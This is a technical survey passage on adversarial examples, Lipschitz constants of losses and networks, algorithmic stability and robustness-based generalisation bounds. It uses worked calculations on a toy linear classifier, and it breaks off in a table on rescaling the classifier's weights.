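# Robustness as insensitivity of the loss to small input perturbations: algorithmic stability, Lipschitz measures and certificates for neural networks

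## Losses, perturbations and Lipschitz constants

A machine learning model is robust, in one common sense, if it makes similar errors on similar inputs. An image classifier that recognises a cat in a photograph should still recognise it after a change too small to see, and if it was wrong before, it should be about as wrong afterwards. Learning theorists use a version of this property, called algorithmic robustness, to help explain why a model does well on new data. People who test finished models have the more practical aim of finding how much a small change in the input can change the error. They express this as a slope, the change in error per unit of change in the input, and the largest such slope is a Lipschitz constant.

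### The discovery of adversarial examples

Researchers began to study the slope because trained networks turned out to be very steep in places where most people had assumed they were flat. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to construct *adversarial examples* in 2013. These are inputs that have been deliberately changed by a small amount so that the model misclassifies them. Researchers had already built such inputs against linear spam filters in 2004.

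In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried. They could make AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, answer "ostrich" for pictures of other things. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

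Random noise did far less harm than adversarial perturbations to one small network that classified handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel brought its accuracy down to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 gave an error rate of only 4.3%. So the network was unstable in only a few directions, and someone who tested it with noise alone would have thought it safe. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that adversarial perturbations in general take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

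The other group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online version of a 2013 conference paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) let an attacker alter a malicious file within a maximum distance, using gradient descent to lower the detector's score. The attacker added keywords to PDF files carrying malware. These changes were perceptible, but they did not need to be hidden. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector.

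More than a decade later, the problem remains unsolved. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report on a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy drops to 0% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255.

### Scores, losses and perturbation balls

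A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel intensities, and computes a *score* for each class (many papers call these scores logits). It predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. It is zero on the *decision boundary*, where two classes tie for the highest score.

The *loss* also takes the true label into account. It is a number saying how bad the prediction is for a given input and its label. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write as

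loss = log(1 + Σ exp(f_k(x) − f_y(x))),

where f_y is the score of the true class y and the sum runs over every other class k. Only the gaps between scores enter this formula. The loss is close to zero when the true class is far ahead, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the true class is far behind.

A *perturbation* δ is a list of changes, one for each coordinate of the input, and a norm measures its size. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

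- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation with ℓ∞ norm 0.01 may alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.01.

The *perturbation ball* of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. It is round under the ℓ2 norm and a cube under ℓ∞, where the corners lie at Euclidean distance ε√d from x in d dimensions. The choice of norm therefore determines which inputs count as similar. Biggio and colleagues held that the norm should reflect how hard the change is for the attacker to make, so they counted added keywords using the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

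An *attack* is an optimisation procedure that searches a perturbation ball for an input that the model gets wrong or that has a high loss. Some attacks fix the radius and try to maximise the loss. Others, like the one Szegedy and colleagues used, look for the nearest input that the model misclassifies. For neural networks this search is not convex, so it can get stuck, and no practical attack is guaranteed to find the nearest such input.

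### From slopes to gradients

For a function f that maps the input to a single number, such as the margin or the loss, the slope between two different inputs x and y is the ratio |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of this ratio, which is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The *global* constant is the supremum over all pairs of inputs, while the *local* constant of a perturbation ball is the supremum over pairs inside that ball.

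The function has to be a score or a loss, not the predicted label. The label jumps at the decision boundary, as Brau and colleagues point out, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The local Lipschitz constant is also preferable to the global one. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over wide regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. Its global constant would reflect only the transitions and would not show how safe an input in the middle of a flat region is.

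Papers define the "local Lipschitz constant" differently, so two papers that report one may report different numbers. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, take the steepest slope between any two points in the region, which is the definition used here. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) measures slopes only from the original input. The two definitions give different values even for the ReLU function, max(0, y). If the original input is y = −1 and can move by up to 2, the steepest slope from that input is 1/2, because the function stays at 0 until y = 0 and then climbs to 1 at y = 1. Between two positive points, the slope is 1. The constant measured from a fixed input is never larger than the other, so it gives tighter bounds for questions about a single input.

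For a smooth function, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm in the ball, so we don't need to check all pairs of points. The gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes with each coordinate.

1. Take two points x and y in the ball. A ball is convex, so the straight line between them stays inside it.
2. The total change f(y) − f(x) is the sum of the tiny changes along that line, and each tiny change is the dot product of the local gradient with a tiny step.
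3. By Hölder's inequality, a dot product is at most the norm of the step times the *dual norm* of the gradient. So the slope between x and y cannot exceed the largest dual gradient norm in the ball.
4. In the other direction, go to a place where the gradient is largest and take a very small step in the worst direction. The slope of that step comes as close as one likes to the gradient's dual norm, so no smaller constant would do.

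The dual norm of a vector z is the largest dot product of z with any step of size at most 1. For ℓ2 steps, the worst direction is along the gradient, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. For ℓ∞ steps, an attacker can move every coordinate by the full allowance in whichever direction raises f, so the effects add up and the dual norm is ℓ1. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the general rule that when steps are measured in the ℓp norm, gradients are measured in the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

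ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists, but Jordan and Dimakis proved that the result still holds if one uses the gradients of the smooth pieces around each kink, and their averages. Software can compute the wrong gradient where a ReLU's input is zero. For example, the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to zero. Almost all choices of network weights avoid this problem, with the exceptions forming a set of measure zero.

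### A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions

One small classifier will serve for most of the calculations that follow. It has two classes and 10,000 input coordinates, which may take any real value. With two classes a single number is enough, so let g be the first class's score minus the second's:

g(x) = w·x, with every one of the 10,000 weights in w equal to 0.02.

The classifier predicts the first class when g is positive, and the size of g is the margin. The chosen input has g = 1, and its true label is the first class. The gradient of g is w at every input, so the global and local Lipschitz constants of g are equal and easy to compute. The cross-entropy formula becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.313 at the chosen input. The gradient of this loss is w times −1/(1 + e^g), a factor whose size is 0.269 at g = 1.

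| At the chosen input | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score g | √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2 | 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/200 = 0.005 |
| Dual gradient norm of the loss | 0.269 × 2 = 0.538 | 0.269 × 200 = 53.8 |

The distances are calculated by dividing the margin by the slope. Hein and Andriushchenko show that this quotient is exact for linear classifiers. For other models, a similar quotient gives the certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

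Lowering every coordinate by 0.005 attains both distances. This perturbation reduces g from 1 to 0, and it has ℓ∞ norm 0.005 and ℓ2 norm 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5. If the coordinates were pixels, with a distance of 1 from black to white, each would change by little more than one grey level.

The example follows an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n coordinates may move by ε and the average weight has size m, the score can move by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of coordinates even when ε is fixed. If the example had 100 coordinates instead of 10,000, with the same weights and margin, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary would be 0.5, a hundred times larger. The paper also reports a test on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in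 the direction that increased the loss raised the error rate to 99%.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each input. This is more doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that an input and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along random ones. The linear classifier therefore illustrates well how small changes add up, but not how the slope of a real network varies from place to place.

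### Found slopes and proven bounds

That variation makes the Lipschitz constant of a network hard to determine, since nobody can inspect every point of a ball in thousands of dimensions. One option is to evaluate the model at finitely many perturbed inputs and record the steepest slope among them, which gives a *sampled estimate*. The other is to use the model's weights to derive an *upper bound*, a number that no slope in the ball can exceed.

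The linear classifier's loss is curved, so its slope varies within the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around the chosen input. At the centre, the gradient norm is 0.538. The loss rises from 0.313 at the centre to 0.693 at the nearest point on the decision boundary, an average slope of 0.38/0.5 = 0.76. The local Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 0.76, but these values don't rule out a steeper slope elsewhere in the ball.

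The score has slope 2, so it can fall by at most 1 within a distance of 0.5, and g stays at or above zero throughout the ball. For such g, the factor 1/(1 + e^g) is at most 1/2, so the gradient norm of the loss is at most 1/2 × 2 = 1. The norm is exactly 1 at the boundary point, so the local constant is 1. Using only the fact that the factor is always below 1 gives an upper bound of 2, which is correct but twice the local constant.

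Attacks are one-sided in the same way. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but a failed one may only mean that the search was weak. Biggio and colleagues' neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than their linear detectors, because the score was nearly flat far from the boundary and the search made no progress on many files. Evasion became far more successful once they added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured with attacks can overestimate the true value but not underestimate it, because a stronger attack may yet be found.

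Upper bounds can overstate a network's sensitivity. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the slope of each layer of AlexNet and cautioned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds rule them out. Any slope observed in a network is only a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, so establishing an upper bound requires a proof.

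## Stability and robustness in learning theory

Learning theory studies how well a model performs on data it has not seen. A learning algorithm receives n training examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution and returns a model with a low average loss on them. The model's expected loss on a new draw is usually higher, and the difference is the *generalisation gap*. When the gap is small, the training loss is a good estimate of the loss on new data, but both can still be high, as they are for a model that guesses at random.

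Two properties can keep the generalization gap small. An algorithm has *algorithmic stability* if replacing one training example barely changes the losses of the model it returns. It has *algorithmic robustness* if the model it returns has similar losses on a training example and on any new example close to it. A Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is directly relevant to robustness, but not to stability.

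### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the best-known version of stability, which limits how far any loss can move when one training example disappears. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, replace the example instead of removing it, and they let the algorithm make random choices. Write A(S) for the model that algorithm A returns on training set S, and f(A(S); z) for its loss on an example z. The algorithm is *uniformly stable* with constant ε_stab if, for all training sets S and S′ of size n that differ in at most one example, and for every z,

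E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε_stab,

where the expectation covers only the algorithm's own randomness. This is a strict requirement. It applies to every pair of training sets, however unlikely, and to every test example.

In return, the expected generalisation gap is at most ε_stab. The proof uses a swap:

1. Draw n training examples and, separately, n spare examples from the same distribution.
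2. Replace training example i with spare i and train again. The spare is now a training example like any other. By symmetry, the new model's expected loss on it equals the original model's expected loss on training example i.
3. The original model never saw spare i, so its expected loss on that spare is its expected loss on new data.
4. The two models come from training sets that differ in one example, so their expected losses on spare i differ by at most ε_stab. Averaging over all i gives the result.

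The bound is useful if ε_stab shrinks as n grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that this happens for a large family of algorithms that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the model. *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* shows that if the penalty is λ/2 times the squared norm of the learned function, the stability constant is a fixed number divided by λn, so a stronger penalty or more data makes the algorithm more stable.

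### Stochastic gradient descent

Such results applied to algorithms that find the exact minimum of their objective, which neural network training does not do. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a training example at random and moves the parameters a short step against the gradient of the loss on that example. Hardt and colleagues analysed this procedure by tracking the distance between the parameters of two runs, one on S and one on S′, that make the same random choices.

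With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that S and S′ share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is not too long, applying the same update to both runs cannot push them further apart. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most α_t L, where α_t is the step size and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so the distance grows by at most 2α_t L. Adding this up over T steps, and multiplying by L again to turn a distance between parameters into a difference in loss, gives

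ε_stab ≤ (2L²/n) × (α_1 + … + α_T).

For L = 1, steps of size 0.01 and 50,000 training examples, one pass over the data gives 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2. The guarantee gets worse with longer training, which explains the paper's title. L measures how fast the loss changes with the model's *parameters*, so a model can have a small L and still have a loss that is very steep in the input.

If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some κ > 0 everywhere, every update brings the two runs closer together. The bound becomes 2L²/(κn), however long training lasts.

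Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even a shared update can move the runs further apart. Hardt and colleagues' argument relies on the runs staying identical until they meet the example that differs. The probability of meeting it in the first m steps is at most m/n, and the steps are short by the time it appears because the theorem requires step sizes of at most c/t at step t. For losses between 0 and 1, ε_stab is then roughly T^(1 − 1/(βc+1))/n, up to constant factors, where β limits how fast the gradient can change. The number of steps can therefore grow slightly faster than n before the bound fails. However, a step size that falls as 1/t shrinks much faster than practitioners usually choose. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers the common variant in which each step also includes part of the previous one.

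*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why such results have had little success with deep networks. The non-convex bounds are typically vacuous once the number of steps far exceeds n, which is also when large networks can be expected to fit their training data perfectly. The proofs also require the parameters of the two runs to stay close, even though networks with very different parameters can compute the same function.

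El Harzli and colleagues study ReLU networks that fit every training label exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. These networks are an idealised version of the result of very long training, so the analysis does not have to follow the training steps. It also uses a weaker notion of stability, in which the outputs of the two networks on a new input must be within ε of each other only with high probability. The paper proves that such a network is stable if its early layers form a stable sub-network and the next weight matrix is close to rank one. A rank-one matrix passes on a single number, the component of the signal along one direction. This number cannot be close to zero, because the later layers would then need large weights to reach the correct output, and the network would no longer have the smallest norm. The later layers of both networks must therefore behave the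 same way, even if their weights are very different. Without the low-rank layer, stability can fail, and the paper constructs a minimum-norm network with a stable sub-network whose output still changes by more than a fixed amount.

The theorem assumes that the early layers are stable and does not explain why they would be. Its constant is also large. In the best case, when the matrix at layer k of L is exactly rank-one, the theorem multiplies the sub-network's ε by a factor of order B^(2L−k+1), where B bounds the layer norms of some network that fits the data. For B = 2, ten layers and k = 2, this factor is 2^19, or about 500,000.

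### The definition of algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Robustness and generalization*, took a different approach, based on comparing examples. Let Z be the set of all possible examples, each an input with its label. A learning algorithm is *(K, ε)-robust* if one can divide Z into K disjoint cells such that, for every training set s, every training example s_i in it and every z in Z:

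if s_i and z lie in the same cell, then |loss(s_i) − loss(z)| ≤ ε(s),

where both losses are those of the model trained on s. The number ε may depend on the training set, but the cells may not. One of the two examples must come from the training set, so the definition places no limit on the losses in a cell that contains no training data.

Their first illustration is a classifier whose prediction stays the same within a distance γ of every training input. (Xu and Mannor call γ the margin, but it is a distance between inputs, not a difference between scores.) Cut the input space into cells of diameter at most γ, then split each cell by label. If a new example shares a cell with a training example, it has the same label and gets the same prediction. Both are right or both are wrong, so under the *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, ε is zero. The number of cells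 is

K = 2N(γ/2),

where the *covering number* N(γ/2) is the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that cover the input space. For the linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions, γ would be 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm if every training input had a score of at least 1 in size.

The inventors of ε-empirical noise insensitivity, a score computed from perturbed inputs, cite this definition.

### Neither property implies the other

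Stability compares two models on the same example, while robustness compares one model's losses on two examples. The two are easy to confuse. Xu and Mannor write at one point that robustness implies insensitivity to small disturbances in the training data, although they state the difference clearly a few lines later.

An algorithm can be stable without being robust. Suppose a learner takes inputs between 0 and 1, ignores its training data, and always returns a function that divides this interval into a million equal stripes, classified alternately as positive and negative. The learner is perfectly stable (ε_stab = 0) because changing the training set doesn't affect its output. But moving an input by a millionth flips the prediction. Any cell of width 0.001 contains a thousand stripes, so two examples in it with the same label can have losses of 0 and 1, which makes ε equal to 1.

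Xu and Mannor's definition, however, does not require the cells to be small. One could put every example that the striped function classifies correctly in one cell and every other example in a second cell. The function never changes, so these cells do not depend on the training data, and the learner is (2, 0)-robust. The striped function therefore works as an example only if cells must have a small diameter, an extra condition that "close to a training example" suggests but the definition does not include.

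An algorithm can be robust without being stable. Suppose a learner counts the positive labels in its training set and returns a model that always predicts the positive class if the count is even, and the negative class if it is odd. Either model's loss depends only on the label, so partitioning the examples by label into two cells gives ε = 0. But flipping a single training label changes whether the count is even or odd, which reverses every prediction. The stability constant is therefore 1, the worst possible value for the 0–1 loss, regardless of the size of the training set.

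Neither learner is useful, but both have small generalisation gaps. The striped function does not depend on the training data, so its training loss is an ordinary average over n independent draws. The counting learner's gap is at most the difference between the share of positive labels in the sample and the share in the population. A small gap therefore requires neither stability nor insensitivity to small changes in the input.

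Xu and Mannor also give an example used in practice, the Lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The Lasso is robust when the data are bounded, but its uniform stability constant has a lower bound that does not shrink as n grows.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose an algorithm is (K, ε)-robust and all losses lie between 0 and M. Xu and Mannor's main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

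gap ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The proof needs nothing about the type of model or its number of parameters.

1. *Partition.* Let p_i be the probability that a new example falls in cell i, and q_i the share of training examples in that cell. The expected loss is the sum, over all cells, of p_i times the average loss in cell i.
2. *Concentration.* The cell counts follow a multinomial distribution, like n throws of a loaded die with K faces. By the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, the probability that Σ|q_i − p_i| reaches λ is at most 2^K exp(−nλ²/2). The factor 2^K arises because the sum is twice the largest deviation over all unions of cells, and there are 2^K unions to consider. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.
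3. *Reweighting.* Replace each p_i in the expected loss with q_i. No average loss exceeds M, so this changes the total by at most M Σ|q_i − p_i|.
4. *Comparison within cells.* The reweighted sum and the training loss now give each cell the same weight. Robustness guarantees that each training example's loss is within ε of every loss in its cell, and so also within ε of the cell's average.
5. *Triangle inequality.* The gap is at most the sum of the changes in steps 3 and 4.

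A Lipschitz constant for the loss gives a value for ε. If the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance and no cell has a diameter above γ, two examples in the same cell differ in loss by at most cγ. Xu and Mannor apply this to a neural network with d layers. If the absolute weights into any unit add up to at most α, and the activation function has Lipschitz constant b, the network is robust with ε = (αb)^d γ. The formula has the depth as an exponent and doesn't include the number of hidden units. With α = 2, b = 1 and ten layers, ε is 1,024 times the cell diameter.

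### The number of cells

Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K, and the best trade-off depends on the number of input dimensions. For example, suppose there are 50,000 training examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05, the loss has Lipschitz constant 1, and the labels are ignored. If each input is a single number between 0 and 1, about 55 cells give the smallest bound on the gap, 0.059.

Now let the inputs have ten coordinates, with distance measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Halving the range of each coordinate gives 2^10 = 1,024 cells with ε = 0.5, and the bound is 0.67. Cutting each range into thirds gives 59,049 cells, and the square-root term alone exceeds 1. The bound is then *vacuous*, because no loss exceeds 1 here and the bound would hold for any model.

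With these values of n and M, the bound is vacuous if the number of cells K exceeds about 36,000, even if ε is zero. To keep the square root at 0.1, K can be at most 356. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, and splitting the range of each pixel value in half produces 2^3072 cells, a number with 925 digits. These cells are still much wider than the attacker's limit of 8/255, and using cells of that width would produce 32^3072 of them.

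The result is no better for the linear classifier. Its loss has a global Lipschitz constant of 200 under ℓ∞, so ε = 0.1 requires cells no wider than 0.0005, or at least 2,000 slices per unit of length in each of the 10,000 coordinates.

Xu and Mannor acknowledge that their bound grows exponentially with the dimension for the Lasso and for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained for a large margin, where older methods give linear growth. The older methods exploit the models' linearity, while the robustness argument uses only their Lipschitz constants. The bound does better for a learner that divides the inputs into K fixed regions and predicts the majority label in each. Using those regions as the cells makes ε zero and gives the bound the best possible order, √(K/n). The bound also improves on an earlier one by a logarithmic factor for large-margin classifiers in general.

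### Pseudo-robustness and weak robustness

The original definition has to hold for every training example, so a single example close to the decision boundary can spoil it. Xu and Mannor therefore define *pseudo-robustness*, which requires the condition for only n̂ of the n training examples. The bound becomes

gap ≤ (n̂/n) ε + M ((n − n̂)/n + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)),

which treats each exception as if its loss could be wrong by the full M. If 2% of the training images lie within a distance γ of the boundary and the rest lie further away, the exceptions add 0.02 to the bound when M = 1. The number of cells matters as much as before.

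They also prove that a form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. This applies to neither of the definitions above but to a third one, *weak robustness*, which concerns an endless sequence of training examples. Train on the first n of them and consider fresh test samples, also of size n. The learning method is weakly robust if there are sets D_n of such test samples for which two conditions hold:

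- the probability that a fresh sample belongs to D_n tends to 1 as n grows;
- the largest difference between the model's training loss and its average loss on any sample in D_n tends to 0.

The theorem states that the generalisation gap tends to zero for a given sequence of training examples exactly when the method is weakly robust for that sequence.

The theorem does not show that a model must be insensitive to small input changes in order to generalise, because weak robustness does not involve cells or distances between examples. By the law of large numbers, the average loss on a large fresh sample is almost always close to the expected loss, so the definition of weak robustness nearly restates that the generalisation gap vanishes, without giving a rate. The learner that always returns the striped function is weakly robust, even though its predictions flip every millionth.

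### Bounds that use the training data

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, attacked the dependence on K. Other researchers had already shown that √K is unavoidable for the worst possible distribution. But real data may be far from the worst case, with nearly all examples in a few cells. The new bound therefore counts only the cells that contain training examples. If there are T such cells, the square root in Xu and Mannor's bound gives way to

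ζ × [(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n],

where ζ is the largest loss of the trained model. The total number of cells now matters only through its logarithm. If the probabilities of the cells, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially, Kawaguchi and colleagues show that T grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

In the ten-dimensional example, one could now cut each coordinate into ten slices, giving ten billion cells with ε = 0.1. If the training data occupied only 20 of them, the gap would be at most 0.37. The old bound would be too large to be useful with that many cells.

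For whole images the logarithm is still too large. With 2^3072 cells, ln(2K/δ) is about 2,133, and the bound for 50,000 examples is vacuous once the data occupy three cells. The theorem also allows one to pass the images through a fixed function and partition its output, which could be low-dimensional. Kawaguchi and colleagues report near-exponential improvements over the old bound on real data and in theoretical models, but the old bound is so large that these improvements do not by themselves make the new one informative.

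Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, objected to the other term, ε, which is a maximum over all cells that contain training data. Under the 0–1 loss, ε equals 1 if even one of these cells contains a training example that the classifier gets right and a possible example that it gets wrong. The bound is then useless, however good the classifier is. They argue that this happens even to the Bayes classifier, the best one possible, when the classes overlap.

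They state this for every finite partition, but it doesn't hold for all of them. If the Bayes classifier is a simple threshold, four cells avoid the problem, one for each combination of label and side of the threshold. The loss is constant in each cell, so ε is zero. In practice, though, the cells have to be chosen before training, when nobody knows where the network's boundary will be, so some cell containing training data will almost certainly straddle it.

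Than and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average, Σ(n_i/n) ε_i, where n_i is the number of training examples in cell i and ε_i is the largest difference in loss between any of those training examples and any possible example in the cell. If cells with ε_i = 1 hold 1% of the training data and ε_i is zero everywhere else, this term is 0.01 instead of 1. The bound applies to a single trained model and requires no assumption about the algorithm, so it can be used to compare two networks.

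A second version also averages over the examples within each cell, instead of taking the worst one. Than and colleagues report that two of their bounds are often non-vacuous for deep networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A practical drawback of the averaged version is that it contains an expected difference in loss over new examples, which one can't compute from the training set alone. Anyone with enough extra labelled data to estimate this difference could measure the test loss directly.

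### Input sensitivity and test error in experiments

A vacuous bound may still identify a quantity that matters for generalisation. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that react less to changes in their input also have smaller generalisation gaps. They trained thousands of fully connected networks, some with up to 65 layers or 65,536 units per layer, on four image datasets. The main comparison included 2,160 networks that correctly classified every training image in CIFAR-10 and 2,097 that correctly classified at least 99.9% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Since all these networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, differences in training accuracy could not explain differences in accuracy on new data.

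The main measure is the norm of the *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every input coordinate. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is averaged over test images and requires no labels. The squared norm is proportional to the expected squared change in the probabilities when slight Gaussian noise is added to the input, so it measures average sensitivity rather than the steepest slope an attacker could find.

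Across all four datasets, networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect only:

- correct or random training labels;
- training with or without shifted copies of the images;
- ReLUs or a saturating activation function;
- small batches of examples or the full training set at each step.

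In each comparison, the choice that gave the smaller gap also gave the lower Jacobian norm. A second measure, the number of times the network switches from one linear piece to another along a path of shifted images, did not work for comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks switch more often anyway.

Sensitivity also varies with the input, which a global Lipschitz constant does not capture. When Novak and colleagues moved the input of a digit classifier around an ellipse through three training images, the Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each image. Along random ellipses, far from any data, the norm stayed roughly constant.

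Among individual test images, those with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones. The linear classifier shows how this can happen. At its usual input, where the score is 1 and the prediction is correct, the norm is 0.56. At an input of the same class with a score of −10, the prediction is wrong and the loss is 10, but the norm is only 0.00013, because the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong class and small input changes barely alter it.

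This evidence is correlational and covers only fully connected networks on image classification. Novak and colleagues attribute the correlation to the task, since small changes to a natural image rarely change what it shows. They warn against assuming it holds for problems such as weather forecasting, where small input changes may matter a great deal.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the experiments to convolutional networks, adding random noise to the input. Sensitivity again correlated with the test loss, and two common training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation, reduced both. Even when measured before training, sensitivity predicted the test loss, so it could be used to choose between architectures without training them. A correlation that already exists in untrained networks must come at least partly from the architecture.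 Xu and Mannor's theorem cannot account for that part, because it compares the losses of a trained model near its training examples.

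## Does an insensitive loss mean a robust model?

Novak and colleagues' correlation holds across thousands of networks, so we cannot use it to predict whether a particular model will withstand perturbed inputs. To judge a single model by the slope of its loss, we need an argument that links a small slope to correct predictions, and each premise of that argument can fail.

### The argument and its premises

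Take an input x with true label y, and a perturbation ball of radius ε around it.

1. *Bounded slope.* Inside the ball, the loss has Lipschitz constant L.
2. *Low starting loss.* The loss at x itself is small.
3. *A low loss means a correct prediction.* Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. If the loss is below log 2, or 0.693, that probability is above 1/2 and no other class can have a higher score.
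4. *Fixed label.* Every input in the ball has the true label y.

By the definition of a Lipschitz constant, a perturbation δ changes the loss by at most L‖δ‖, and ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Therefore

loss(x + δ) ≤ loss(x) + Lε.

If the right-hand side is below 0.693, the model classifies every input in the ball correctly.

For the linear classifier, the loss at the chosen input is 0.313, and its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 is 1. The inequality therefore guarantees a correct prediction for perturbations smaller than 0.693 − 0.313 = 0.38, although the decision boundary is 0.5 away. The guaranteed radius is smaller because it is based on the loss rising at a rate of 1 the whole way, and the loss reaches that rate only at the boundary. With more than two classes, the threshold of 0.693 is also stricter than necessary. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3,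 and the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.92 but the prediction is still correct.

### The loss function and the network

The slope of the loss has two sources, the network and the loss function. Suppose the scores change by at most Λ per unit of change in the input, and the loss by at most λ per unit of change in the scores. Then

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ λ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ λΛ ‖δ‖,

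so L is at most λΛ.

For cross-entropy, let p be the probability of the true class. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the true class's score, and with respect to any other score it is the probability of that class. Those other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the ℓ2 norm of the gradient is at most √2 × (1 − p), and λ is at most √2 when changes in the scores are measured with the ℓ2 norm. With the ℓ∞ norm, λ is at most 2, because the absolute derivatives add up to 2(1 − p).

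Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, show that the average loss under attack is at most the average loss on unperturbed inputs plus λΛε, where λ and Λ are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network, and ε is the maximum size of the perturbation. The choice of loss function fixes λ, so they try to make Λ small. Their training method keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal so that no layer stretches ℓ2 distances, and it uses weighted averages instead of sums where branches of the network meet. They also point out that λΛ appears in Xu and Mannor's generalisation bound, multiplied by the cell diameter, so reducing λΛ tightens both bounds.

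In the linear example, let the two scores be g/2 and −g/2. Then Λ = √2 and λΛ = 2, the same upper bound as before.

The factor 1 − p makes the loss gradient an unreliable measure of robustness. The gradient is small if the scores barely respond to the input, but also if the model is almost certain of the right class. A model can become almost certain without any change to its decision boundary.

### Rescaling the weights

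Multiplying every weight of the linear classifier by a positive number c makes the score c times as large everywhere but doesn't change its sign, so the classifier makes the same predictions as before. At the chosen input, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−c)) and its gradient norm becomes 2c/(1 + e^c).

| Weights multiplied by | Loss | Gradient norm at the input | Steepest slope within 0.5 | Radius from the inequality | Distance to the boundary |
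|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 10 | 0.069 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.538 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.5 |

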